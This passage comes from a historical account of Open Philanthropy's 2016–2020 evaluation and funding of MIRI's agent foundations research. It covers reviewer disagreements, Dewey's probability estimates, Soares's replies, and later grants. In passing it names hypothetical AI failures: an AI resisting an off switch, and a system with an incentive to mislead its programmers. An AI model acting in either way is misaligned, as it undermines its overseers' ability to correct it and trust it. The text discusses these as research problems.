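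Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially its relevance to safer AI. He talked to MIRI's staff many times. He had done alignment research at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and had worked with MIRI before. Beckstead asked MIRI about management, staffing and budgets. When all the reviews were in, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

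### Findings

The advisors generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from advanced AI. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to reach, and some thought versions of MIRI's research direction could have significant value if researchers pursued them effectively. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI (AI that changes society on a vast scale) through deep learning within the next 20 years.

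Both groups found the progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. That paper's outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone towards the formal analysis of systems that partly understand themselves. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews.

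Open Philanthropy also asked its advisors to judge the reviewed work as a whole. It summarised their view as being that the work was roughly what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. The advisors considered the lack of supervision important, and thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

That comparison applied to only five pieces of work, not to MIRI as a whole. MIRI had put out ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Even Gregory Lewis, who criticised MIRI at length in the comments on its fundraising appeal that autumn, thought the comparison harsh for this reason. The comparison also measured how hard the results were to produce rather than how good MIRI was at choosing problems, which was what MIRI chiefly claimed to offer.

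### Disagreements among the reviewers

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five reviews by outsiders and four by advisors. Both outside reviewers of the paper on delays estimated how hard its results would be to reproduce. One thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought a postdoc or junior professor who knew the subject would need a couple of weeks to replicate them, and a month or two to write up a correct argument.

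The second reviewer also found gaps in the proof, including a step that treated a random quantity as fixed. This may explain part of the difference, since finding an idea can take much less time than proving it properly. Soares later told Lewis that the authors had finished the proof in less than a week. Neither reviewer thought the result was important, so their disagreement is not a reason to rate the paper more highly. But if two specialists can differ this much over one theorem, the estimate of "one to three years" for all five pieces of work can only be a rough one.

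The advisors disagreed more about how to weigh the facts than about the facts themselves. Two advisors reviewed the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, and both doubted that practical AI systems would run into the logical obstacle it addressed. One still rated the work "fairly typical" of proposed safety research, about as promising as the applications to the Future of Life Institute. This advisor found its assumptions moderately less plausible than those behind some other safety work, but found the case for its relevance, given those assumptions, significantly stronger. The other rated it less promising than usual, reasoning that if AI did work by proving theorems, it would probably take much longer to arrive and there would probably be easier ways around the problem. The second advisor also said that people might build tools instead of agents, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012.

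Both advisors said they were not well qualified to judge the paper's technical merit. The outside reviewer, who was, noticed that Fallenstein and Kumar had described a proof system inside HOL but did not appear to have built a program there that could check its proofs. A self-updating system would need such a program, and neither advisor had mentioned the issue. The reviewer's contributory expertise supplied what the advisors lacked, much as the laser specialists' expertise did for Barish.

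### Judging from machine learning

An advisor's review of *Inductive Coherence* is the clearest example of referred expertise in the exercise. The advisor compared the paper with AlphaGo, a program that plays Go and estimates its chance of winning from each position. If AlphaGo can move from one position to another that it rates as winning, it should rate the first as winning too. This is analogous to the logical relations in MIRI's paper. The advisor expected that studying a real system like AlphaGo would easily yield stronger results of the same kind.

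The advisor's larger complaint was about guarantees that hold only eventually. *Inductive Coherence* concerns what a program does given enough time, and would allow it to be certain of something false in the meantime. The advisor wanted to know whether a given system behaves reasonably when it must act after a limited time. The review cited work on Q-learning as an example of better research. Q-learning is a popular method of reinforcement learning that systematically overestimates how good a situation is. Researchers had found a correction, called double Q-learning, that improved the performance of modern systems.

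Collins and colleagues would call this technical referred expertise, because the advisor was applying detailed knowledge of machine learning to a problem in mathematical logic. Such expertise depends on interactional expertise in the new field, which the advisor was not confident of having. The advisor listed "I haven't understood this result and have misjudged it" among the ways the paper might prove relevant, and added that this was very possible.

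The advisor who reviewed the paper on delays was similarly unsure which obstacles MIRI had in mind, and had to speculate about why it cared. After talking to the other reviewers, the advisor understood the agenda better and added another reason MIRI might care. A system with a flexible enough model might avoid many errors on unfamiliar data. The remaining errors would largely come from limited computation, and a theory of logical uncertainty could help measure them. The advisor still preferred to assume that designers would get the model wrong and to make systems robust to that.

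Soares told Lewis that MIRI had not talked much with Olah, Amodei or Steinhardt about the reasoning behind its agenda. Steinhardt and Amodei had debated MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, but that was one meeting about MIRI's general approach. So most of the advisors knew MIRI's language only in part, according to the third of the tests drawn from Collins. They were better qualified to predict that deep learning would be important, because that was a judgement about their own field.

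### The grant

Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It recommended $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. MIRI called this its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend similar sums for stronger, though not the strongest, academic grantees, but stated that it did not consider MIRI's research alone to be worth as much as theirs.

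Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant did not depend on the technical merit of agent foundations. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving an AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. The advisors and staff generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. MIRI had also inspired or assisted other researchers who seemed to be doing useful work. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to increase the number of people thinking carefully about AI safety, mostly without drawing them away from places where they would do more good.

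Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's unusual pessimism, because it thought somebody should look for ways standard approaches could fail. MIRI was about to spend a significant part of its time on a second agenda based on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy had not thoroughly reviewed but thought it might like better. Part of the money was payment for MIRI's time. Senior staff had spent far longer on the review than charities usually spent on GiveWell's evaluations, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more of their time in future.

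Open Philanthropy had other reasons against making a larger grant. It thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to be associated with MIRI. Apart from Taylor, MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy and its advisors shared the intuition that safety research works best in close contact with the most advanced systems.

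Open Philanthropy's main stated reason for rejecting the larger grant was the unfavourable technical assessment. It still made a smaller grant, largely because of judgements about people and a track record, which a generalist can make. Karnofsky had been making such judgements about MIRI since 2012.

### How Open Philanthropy treated its own doubt

Open Philanthropy called its finding on relevance particularly tentative, and it let that uncertainty affect the grant. MIRI had worked on AI risks for many years while few others did. If its research was better than the review judged, supporting it could be very valuable, especially since traditional funders were unlikely to do so.

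Differences among the advisors added to the doubt. Christiano had been thinking about relevant topics for longer than the other three, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and see better how MIRI's work could address it. Collins and Evans would expect this, since they measure interactional expertise by time spent in conversation with specialists. A funder who accepted their view would give Christiano's opinion the most weight.

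Christiano's optimism may have been a cause of his long interest as well as a result, since people who find a subject promising are more likely to stay with it. He had also worked with MIRI, which gave him a better understanding of it but made him less independent. He was only relatively optimistic. In its question session, MIRI reported that he and Soares disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI without a principled understanding of its abstract reasoning, and that both considered this a central reason for working on different projects.

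Open Philanthropy treated Christiano's view as a reason to keep supporting MIRI, but did not let it override the majority's view. It expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, and said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case. It also promised to publish its detailed reasoning later. Until then, readers had nine reviews of three papers but no account of the arguments at the day-long meeting, where the advisors had discussed the relevance of the whole agenda. Dewey published his own reasoning, including probabilities, in 2017.

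### What MIRI predicted

Before sending the papers out, Beckstead asked Soares to predict how the reviewers would respond. Soares warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers. The table gives his probabilities for the outside reviewers.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed |
| Learning with unbounded delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Neither was impressed, and one found gaps in the proof |
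| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews, counting the advisors' |
| Reflection in HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | The one reviewer was impressed |

He was broadly right, with two exceptions. The paper on HOL received a good review, which he had given only a 10 per cent chance. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, but one reviewer found that the proof did not establish it. That reviewer suspected that the authors could repair the argument, and Taylor published clarifications.

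MIRI's more important prediction was that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is true, bad reviews are weak evidence. Soares's figures for *Inductive Coherence* imply an 80 per cent chance that a reviewer would be unimpressed, even though he believed the work was useful. Suppose the chance would be 95 per cent if the work were worthless. An unimpressed reviewer then multiplies the odds that the work is useful by 80/95, or about 0.84. A donor who began at 50 per cent should fall only to about 46 per cent. (The 95 per cent is invented for the example.)

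Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect this before the reviews began. He thought that progress in AI safety consisted mainly of getting clear about problems. For example, people joke that they want AI to have an off switch but that holding it might be dangerous, whereas a researcher recognises the unsolved problem of designing an AI that is indifferent to whether anybody uses the switch. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for such a design failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a good deal of progress. He expected the techniques that eventually worked to have simple cores, which a reviewer would read and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." By this standard, the time a graduate student would need was the wrong measure of the work.

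The prediction does not justify dismissing the whole review, however. The reviewer of the paper on HOL was impressed without any long discussion, so an outsider could appreciate MIRI's work. Other reviewers gave reasons that anyone with the training could check, such as the gaps in the proof or the lack of natural examples in *Inductive Coherence*. Open Philanthropy was still unconvinced after Dewey's 100 hours and many conversations. The prediction is also not evidence in MIRI's favour. A donor who can learn nothing from experts' doubts has little more to go on than MIRI's own opinion of its work. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw no compelling alternative, beyond the conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

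The reviews support the narrower conclusion that the two papers on logical uncertainty were modest as computer science. Soares agreed, but he valued how they fitted together. The obvious methods for respecting logical relations and for learning from patterns each failed at the other task. Trying to reconcile the two methods had led Garrabrant to logical induction, which does both and which MIRI considered much more significant. Soares had thought of the two papers as a single result, but the reviewers were asked about each separately. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction. By October MIRI could report that Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist, thought the finished paper important.

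A misunderstanding made this worse. Soares had told Beckstead that the paper on delays had an 8 per cent chance of impressing outsiders. According to Soares, Open Philanthropy took him to mean that the outside reviews would be uninformative but the advisors' reviews would still be useful. He had meant that the papers were poor evidence of MIRI's output, and that the advisors would need to discuss the details with MIRI. He was surprised that Open Philanthropy relied so heavily on the advisors' reviews, and Open Philanthropy had not expected his surprise. MIRI had also offered a paper on game theory that a leading AI conference had accepted, and Soares gave it at least a 40 per cent chance of a good outside review. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. Like Collins's team with its software firm, Open Philanthropy had to specify what it wanted before it knew which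 details would matter.

### Soares's replies

Soares accepted many of the criticisms, and agreed with pretty much all of one harsh review of the paper on delays, but he contested several technical points. One reviewer suggested a simpler standard method, which weights each predictor by its past success. Soares answered that the paper already contained an example designed to show that this method fails. An outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* objected that its method, which works through every possible proof, would take far too long to produce reasonable probabilities. Soares replied that existing theories of ideal learning could not be computed even in principle, so a method that was merely very slow was progress.

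He did not think such details explained why MIRI and the advisors preferred different research. He thought making a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be much harder than the advisors did. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI people would build first. He agreed that double Q-learning was good research, but he expected the machine-learning community to do such work anyway and wanted MIRI to work on what others would neglect. He admitted that his choice of problems depended partly on mathematical intuitions that he found very difficult to convey.

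The gap with Dewey surprised Soares most, because Dewey knew the field and both men had spent a long time trying to understand each other. Soares blamed himself for trying to answer when Dewey asked which specific failures an AI would exhibit if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. He thought he should have said that MIRI did not choose its problems in that way. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote up what he had understood, and Soares discovered that Dewey had not understood many of his explanations.

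Lewis thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or doing mediocre research than that so many capable people had failed to understand it. Christiano and Dewey had both worked with MIRI, so he could hardly imagine a fairer review. He wrote that blaming misunderstanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares answered that ideas developed over a decade, with no textbooks or courses to teach them, might well take longer than one review to explain. He conceded that a cautious donor was right to wait for clearer successes. Lewis lost a $1,000 bet that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable to MIRI's research.

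Other donors may have taken Lewis's view in the meantime. MIRI's autumn fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 people, against a target of $750,000. Soares worried that donors expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI from then on, or thought Open Philanthropy wanted them to hold back. Lewis suspected that a mixed review from a respected funder had made them less enthusiastic. Neither had direct evidence of donors' motives. MIRI made up the shortfall by late December.

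## How far one program officer relied on his advisors in 2017

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its doubts about MIRI's research in more detail, and Daniel Dewey did so in an essay he posted in 2017 for the effective altruism community. By then he led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety research. He wrote only about highly reliable agent design, MIRI's name for the core of agent foundations, and attached rough probabilities to his main conclusions. Open Philanthropy's staff, its technical advisors and people at MIRI commented on a draft. Many disagreed with him, and some with one another. He chose not to revise the draft heavily because he wanted to give outsiders a clear record of his views to respond to, and he warned that parts of the essay were very likely wrong.

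### The argument he was assessing

Dewey often came away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp account of why it thought this research so important. He and his colleagues tried to write down detailed versions of the argument, but these neither seemed to capture MIRI's views nor persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff. He fell back on a simpler version, in wording that was his and Karnofsky's:

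- Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
- Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
- Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophe.
- Designers should therefore start from such a description.

He compared this with basic science, which has often uncovered important truths nobody could have predicted. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's research would produce a description anybody could use. Others also had trouble pinning down the argument. Five years later, Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, called the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety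 and were still sorting through the arguments for it.

### From 20 per cent to 10

Dewey put the chance that the research would apply to early advanced AI systems at 25 per cent, with a question mark. He lowered his estimate to about 20 per cent because few AI researchers advocated for the work. This was his probability that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI around the time advanced AI first became possible, if they had done relatively little other alignment research. Once he counted the other research, his estimate fell to about 10 per cent, which he considered the figure that mattered for decisions. Neither the 20 nor the 10 per cent figure accounts for the chance that MIRI would never bring the research to maturity.

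Dewey did not show a calculation. He was about 75 per cent confident that other research was more promising. If that means a 75 per cent chance that other research would leave agent foundations with nothing to add, and if the two questions are independent, the result is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. But they are probably not independent, because if advanced AI turns out to look nothing like today's machine learning, MIRI's research becomes more useful and the other research less useful. Dewey also said that MIRI's own confidence raised the lowest figure he was willing to give.

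| Dewey's reason | Effect on his estimate | Whose judgement he used |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody seems to have used a theory of this kind to design or repair a real AI system | Lowers it | His own, with help from researchers he had talked to |
| The theory may cost too much to apply, or use the wrong concepts | Lowers it | His own |
| Few AI researchers champion the work | Lowers it | AI researchers at large, the 2016 reviewers and especially the advisors |
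| Learning to reason from humans looks more promising | Lowers it | His own, drawing heavily on Christiano |
| MIRI's staff are thoughtful and much more optimistic | Raises it | MIRI's |

On these figures, the agenda lost about 5 percentage points because it lacked advocates and about 10 because of the alternative that Dewey took largely from Christiano. The comparison is rough, since the 25 per cent was already influenced by what researchers had told Dewey.

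### His own technical argument

Dewey thought MIRI wanted a complete set of axioms for each aspect of reasoning. The closest existing examples were Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, and AIXI, an ideal agent built on it. He had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this benefit was much weaker than the one MIRI had in mind.

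Dewey also suspected that the concepts would not fit. In theory, one might describe a neural network that learns to predict its inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how it works or might fail. An approximation practical enough to run might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive, though Dewey admitted that he had gathered no evidence on this last point.

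Soares replied in the comments that AIXI's influence had been limited because it combined insights the field was already using. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better example of what useful basic theory could do. Another commenter suggested a more modest comparison, to temporal logic. Programmers whose software runs several processes at once can use it to state requirements such as "a process that wants a resource will eventually get it". These requirements cover only part of what the software must do, but stating them makes certain errors much easier to avoid. Agent foundations might help in the same way without ever completely describing an AI system.

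Dewey relied most on his own judgment in this part of the essay, where he argued mainly that the approach had no successful precedent. He said evidence that MIRI's results could help with current systems would change his mind. In the comments he proposed AlphaGo as a test, because it has to estimate the results of game calculations too large to complete. One of the advisors had compared MIRI's work with AlphaGo in the 2016 reviews, so even this idea may not have been entirely his own.

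### Relying on the advisors

Dewey would have expected a very promising agenda to win more strong advocates among AI researchers, as some of MIRI's other topics had. For example, researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group in Berkeley, were studying how to specify human values and how to make AI systems accept correction. Open Philanthropy's advisors had consistently found those topics more promising.

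Dewey did not think MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing explained enough of the lack of interest. As far as he could tell, the 2016 reviewers had described the papers accurately, and the paper on reflection had impressed some of them. Reviewers who were merely put off by MIRI would probably have been less accurate and more dismissive. He was only moderately confident that the outside reviewers' views came from technical knowledge and research taste, but he was significantly more confident about the advisors, because he had talked to them much more. He called the advisors' assessment "probably the single biggest data point for me in this section".

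Dewey mostly deferred to his advisors, judging them as people and then adopting their opinion of the research. A busy grantmaker can hardly avoid doing this sometimes, but his check on the advisors was weaker than it looks. He could tell whether a reviewer had described MIRI's aims accurately only if he understood those aims himself, and his misunderstandings with Soares in 2016 suggest that he did not always understand them. A reviewer can also summarise a paper correctly and still miss why it might matter, and one advisor had warned that this could well have happened.

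A commenter who had spent four years in machine learning thought Dewey could learn little from the AI community's response, because most researchers were unaware of MIRI's work. Karnofsky had learned that their silence on AI risk had a similar cause. The objection applies less to the advisors, who had read the papers.

### Relying on a few philosophers

Dewey interpreted philosophers' lack of interest in MIRI's work differently from AI researchers'. Part of MIRI's agenda was decision theory, in particular how an agent should choose when other agents can predict it or are copies of it. He was pretty sure that MIRI had advanced this subject very significantly, although fewer professional philosophers had taken it up than he would have expected. He kept his high opinion of the work and attributed their lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication, an explanation he had found insufficient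 for AI researchers.

He relied mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, and partly on the absence of good objections. He gave his own assessment only a little weight, and wrote that he would have discarded it if the other two considerations had gone the other way.

Dewey noticed the apparent inconsistency and explained it. He knew of philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory and admired it, but of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied highly reliable agent design and thought it good AI research. In both cases, he trusted the few who had studied the work closely over the many who had not. The two groups were also answering different questions, since a philosopher can admire an advance in decision theory without having an opinion on whether it will make AI safer.

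The treatment is therefore consistent, but much depends on who is counted among the few. Dewey did not name the philosophers or say how he had found them. Christiano, the advisor with the longest interest in these topics, was more optimistic than the other three, and MIRI's own researchers had worked on these topics even longer. Dewey gave MIRI's views some weight but treated the advisors as a group. He also admitted that he did not know how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind, and that it would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

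### An alternative from one of the advisors

Dewey halved his estimate because of one alternative, learning to reason from humans. In most machine learning, a system develops its own way of making decisions while it learns to get a high reward or predict its data. Dewey wanted to train the reasoning directly, so that each step matched human demonstrations or won human approval. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. Designers could also make it check with people when a situation was unfamiliar or the possible harm was large.

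Dewey did not think this required a perfect copy of human judgement. He quoted Christiano's argument that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. Christiano pictured the right interpretation of human preferences inside a wide crater of good-enough interpretations. A system that starts anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and improve from there.

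Dewey wrote that his views on this were heavily based on Christiano's writing. In a talk the same year, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) also praised joint research by OpenAI and DeepMind in which people rated a system's behaviour and the system learned from the ratings. He connected this research with Christiano's concept of act-based agents, which he was personally "really optimistic" about. Christiano was thus helping Open Philanthropy judge MIRI's agenda while also supplying the idea that most lowered Dewey's estimate of the agenda's value.

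This doesn't mean that Christiano oversold his idea. In a discussion that a commenter quoted, he put the chance that his overall approach could work at "something like 50-50". Dewey's 75 per cent covered a broader set of approaches, so the figures are not directly comparable. Dewey also listed reasons for doubt. Learned reasoning might be much harder to align in systems far more powerful than people, and parts of MIRI's agenda might turn out to be necessary.

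Wei Dai, a frequent participant in online discussions of alignment, worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because it had received less criticism. He thought people had discussed MIRI's approach online at least ten times as much. Christiano answered that his approach was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. Dewey said he had found Christiano's reasons much easier to understand than anything beyond the basic argument for MIRI's work. This could mean that Christiano had the better idea or only that he had explained it better.

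Some of Dewey's judgement has held up well. Richard Ngo, who later worked at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that Christiano was right to expect progress towards advanced AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. This supports Dewey's doubt that such systems could be understood in MIRI's terms. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) records that MIRI moved away from agent foundations because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time.

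Ngo is much more critical of what happened to the alternative. He argues that the engineering work on human feedback quickly separated from the theory meant to justify it, and that it sped up AI development by contributing to ChatGPT. Christiano disputes that human feedback was very important to ChatGPT. Ngo is also excited about agent foundations again, this time as a way to align systems that other people build from neural networks.

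### Trust in MIRI and the case for funding it

Dewey deferred to MIRI's researchers as well as to his advisors. He called the researchers' optimism an extremely important factor in the agenda's favour, and thought he should give more than a 1 per cent chance to their views being closer to the truth than his. He trusted them because of five years of conversations with them, similar reports from people he trusted, and a large amount of their writing. Like Karnofsky in 2012, Dewey judged the research partly by his opinion of the people, but his opinion of them was far more favourable than Karnofsky's.

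How much money MIRI's work should get depended on more than its 10 per cent chance of being very helpful. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks. MIRI's agenda did less for this because few AI researchers liked it. But other funders were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could expand if it had more money, whereas grants elsewhere in the field also took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

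Dewey wanted enough of this research to continue that people could find out whether it was more important than it looked. MIRI's size at the time seemed about right to him for that, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. One commenter suspected that this intuition depended little on MIRI's size, and suggested asking whether Dewey would have said the same if MIRI had been half or twice as large.

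### Soares's reply

Soares thought Dewey had summarised the case for MIRI's research decently, but he wanted to change the claim that minor mistakes would probably be catastrophic to say that many seemingly small mistakes early in the design can make a system extremely difficult to align later. His example was the early 1970s decision to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, this was still a major source of security flaws.

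He did not expect the code for a very capable AI to be bug-free or proven safe. He thought a design with a serious flaw would most likely not work. If a careful team failed, he thought it would most likely be because it could not build the AI at all, or because it could see that the system was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable time.

Soares also gave less weight than Dewey to unforeseen problems. MIRI often thought about kinds of failure it considered easy to foresee, but it chose to work on basic problems whose solutions would help with many of them at once. As in 2016, he denied that MIRI had a particular disaster in mind when it studied logical uncertainty.

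This confused Dewey, who asked for examples of foreseeable failures that the research addressed. MIRI's side gave several, including a system that has an incentive to mislead its programmers, but said that there was usually no simple link between one research problem and one failure. Dewey said he needed to think more before he could respond well. The conversations since 2016 had not cleared up this misunderstanding.

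### The renewal of October 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the 2016 grant. The named investigator was Nick Beckstead, not Dewey. Beckstead had a doctorate in philosophy and had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the decision largely to two developments. A machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made several more AI grants, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI.

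It did not name the reviewer, but said the person was interested in AI safety and that the machine-learning community generally regarded them as outstanding. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. In effect, it had now found the kind of advocate whose absence Dewey's essay had counted against MIRI.

The praise did not persuade the advisors, and on balance their opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. But Open Philanthropy now saw a "much more robust" case that the research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. It would not normally have made a comparable grant based on one such review, but it also considered MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values, distinctive perspective and history in the field.

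The advisors still had some influence on the outcome. Open Philanthropy trusted the reviewer partly because at least one of its close advisors rated the person as an outstanding researcher. An advisor could therefore vouch for someone whose opinion of MIRI then counted against the advisors' general view.

The renewal was also more consistent with Dewey's essay than its size suggests. Dewey was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget, but some of that money could replace other donations rather than fund growth. A large grant also does not imply that Open Philanthropy expected the research to succeed, since even a 10 per cent chance of success can justify a grant if the benefit would be large enough.

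### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. This was eight times what MIRI would receive over the same length of time. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained that the case for the grant depended mainly on this partnership, not on the research it would fund. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years.

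Open Philanthropy wanted to become closely involved with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best fits, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It also consulted OpenAI's leaders, safety organisations and other AI laboratories.

Two of those advisors, Amodei and Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, and added that both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. From August 2017 it generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website.

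In the comments on Dewey's essay, Wei Dai compared the OpenAI grant with the MIRI review. All four advisors in the MIRI review had a machine learning background or favoured an approach based on machine learning. For the OpenAI grant, however, Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted anyone equally likely to be critical, such as an agent foundations researcher. He thought this looked bad for an organisation that should have been trying to avoid blind spots.

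A commenter who appears to have been Steinhardt, another of the advisors, defended Open Philanthropy. He was critical of deep learning, OpenAI's approach, but still thought the grant was a pretty good idea. He could not think of anybody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had begun with MIRI's approach and moved towards machine learning. He said Open Philanthropy also regularly consulted MIRI's staff, although he did not know whether it had asked them about OpenAI. He conceded that the public explanation of the grant did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy.

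Wei Dai answered with a list of people who knew MIRI's research, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski and Vadim Kosoy. They might have made good critics of the OpenAI grant, but they were not all suited to the MIRI review, because Kosoy had written one of the papers that the reviewers were judging.

The defence is stronger for the MIRI review, where Christiano knew the research well, than for the OpenAI grant, where he and Amodei were in a position to advise on a grant to their own employer. Outsiders could check that OpenAI was a leading laboratory, but whether a partnership with it would reduce the risk was a question of strategy, with no proof or experiment for them to examine. Independent advice was therefore especially important.

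Fowler, a later critic, goes further in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*. He wants objective third parties to re-examine potentially every major decision involving the people responsible for the grant, and he names Karnofsky and Christiano as closely involved. The published account does not support a claim that specific about Christiano. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had discussed the grant with its technical advisors, but did not report what each had said or whether either had stood aside.

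People still disagree about whether MIRI should have received more of the money. In the comments on another post in Ngo's series, *What just happened?*, one critic argued that a larger grant in 2016 would have funded a small team's attempt to build a self-improving AI. Ngo doubted that this was still MIRI's plan by then, and replied that in any case the plan began with theory and so would have failed gracefully. Neither argued about the merits of the papers the advisors had reviewed.

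### Dewey and the three tests

Unlike Karnofsky, Dewey had a home field in alignment research, and he returned to it after leaving Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave him $175,000 in May 2021 to write research summaries and look into possible projects. Its *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects* (2022) records another $175,000, for a website about AI risks and for proposals for safety experiments. Much of this work was explaining and planning research, so it is only modest evidence of contributory expertise.

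Whether Dewey's home field was close enough depends on the question. It was close to MIRI's agenda, and probably closer than his advisors' fields were. But he mainly doubted whether the agenda would apply to advanced AI systems, which he thought might well resemble the machine learning of 2017. The advisors had much more experience relevant to that question, so it was reasonable for him to listen to them.

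He had also been learning MIRI's language. Collins and Evans would count the five years of conversations in his favour, but the confusion over Soares's reply suggests that he was still not fluent. He was learning the language of machine learning at the same time. In his talk, Dewey said that he and his colleagues took a hands-on approach to academic grants and spent a lot of time talking with professors and students about which projects would be most useful. He said this was necessary because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain.

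## Committees, fund managers and pooled judgments, 2018 to 2023

In 2017 Dewey's view of MIRI's research depended heavily on a few advisors. Over the next few years several funders had more people judge each grant, so that decisions would depend less on any one person. Some funders averaged their judges' opinions, and others gave each judge control of part of the money. The difference matters most for groups like MIRI that informed people disagree about sharply.

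### The committee that set MIRI's grants

By February 2019 Open Philanthropy had set up a Committee for Effective Altruism Support to decide how much to give several of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community. Previously a single program officer would have recommended each sum. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the members as staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organisations, but names none of them. The members read material from the grantees, met to discuss it, and voted separately on how to divide a set budget, with the option of saving part of it. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

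Suppose five members are dividing $10 million, and one votes to give $5 million to a group that the other four would give nothing. The group receives the average, $1 million, just as it would if each member had $2 million to divide in the proportions of their vote. Open Philanthropy preferred averages to majority or consensus decisions because it wanted to leave room for individual judgement. It was willing to back work that would probably fail but might do a great deal of good, and a majority might never vote for such work.

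The committee set the size of two grants to MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, the first, in 2019, was $2,652,500 over two years, including some money added that November, and supplemented the three-year grant of 2017. The second, in February 2020, was $7,703,750. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date and said it would last two years, making its yearly rate about three times that of the 2017 grant. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, it would bring Open Philanthropy's support to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 per cent of MIRI's predicted budgets.

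Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide about $1.46 million of the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy later decided not to partner with him, and other funders supplied his share.

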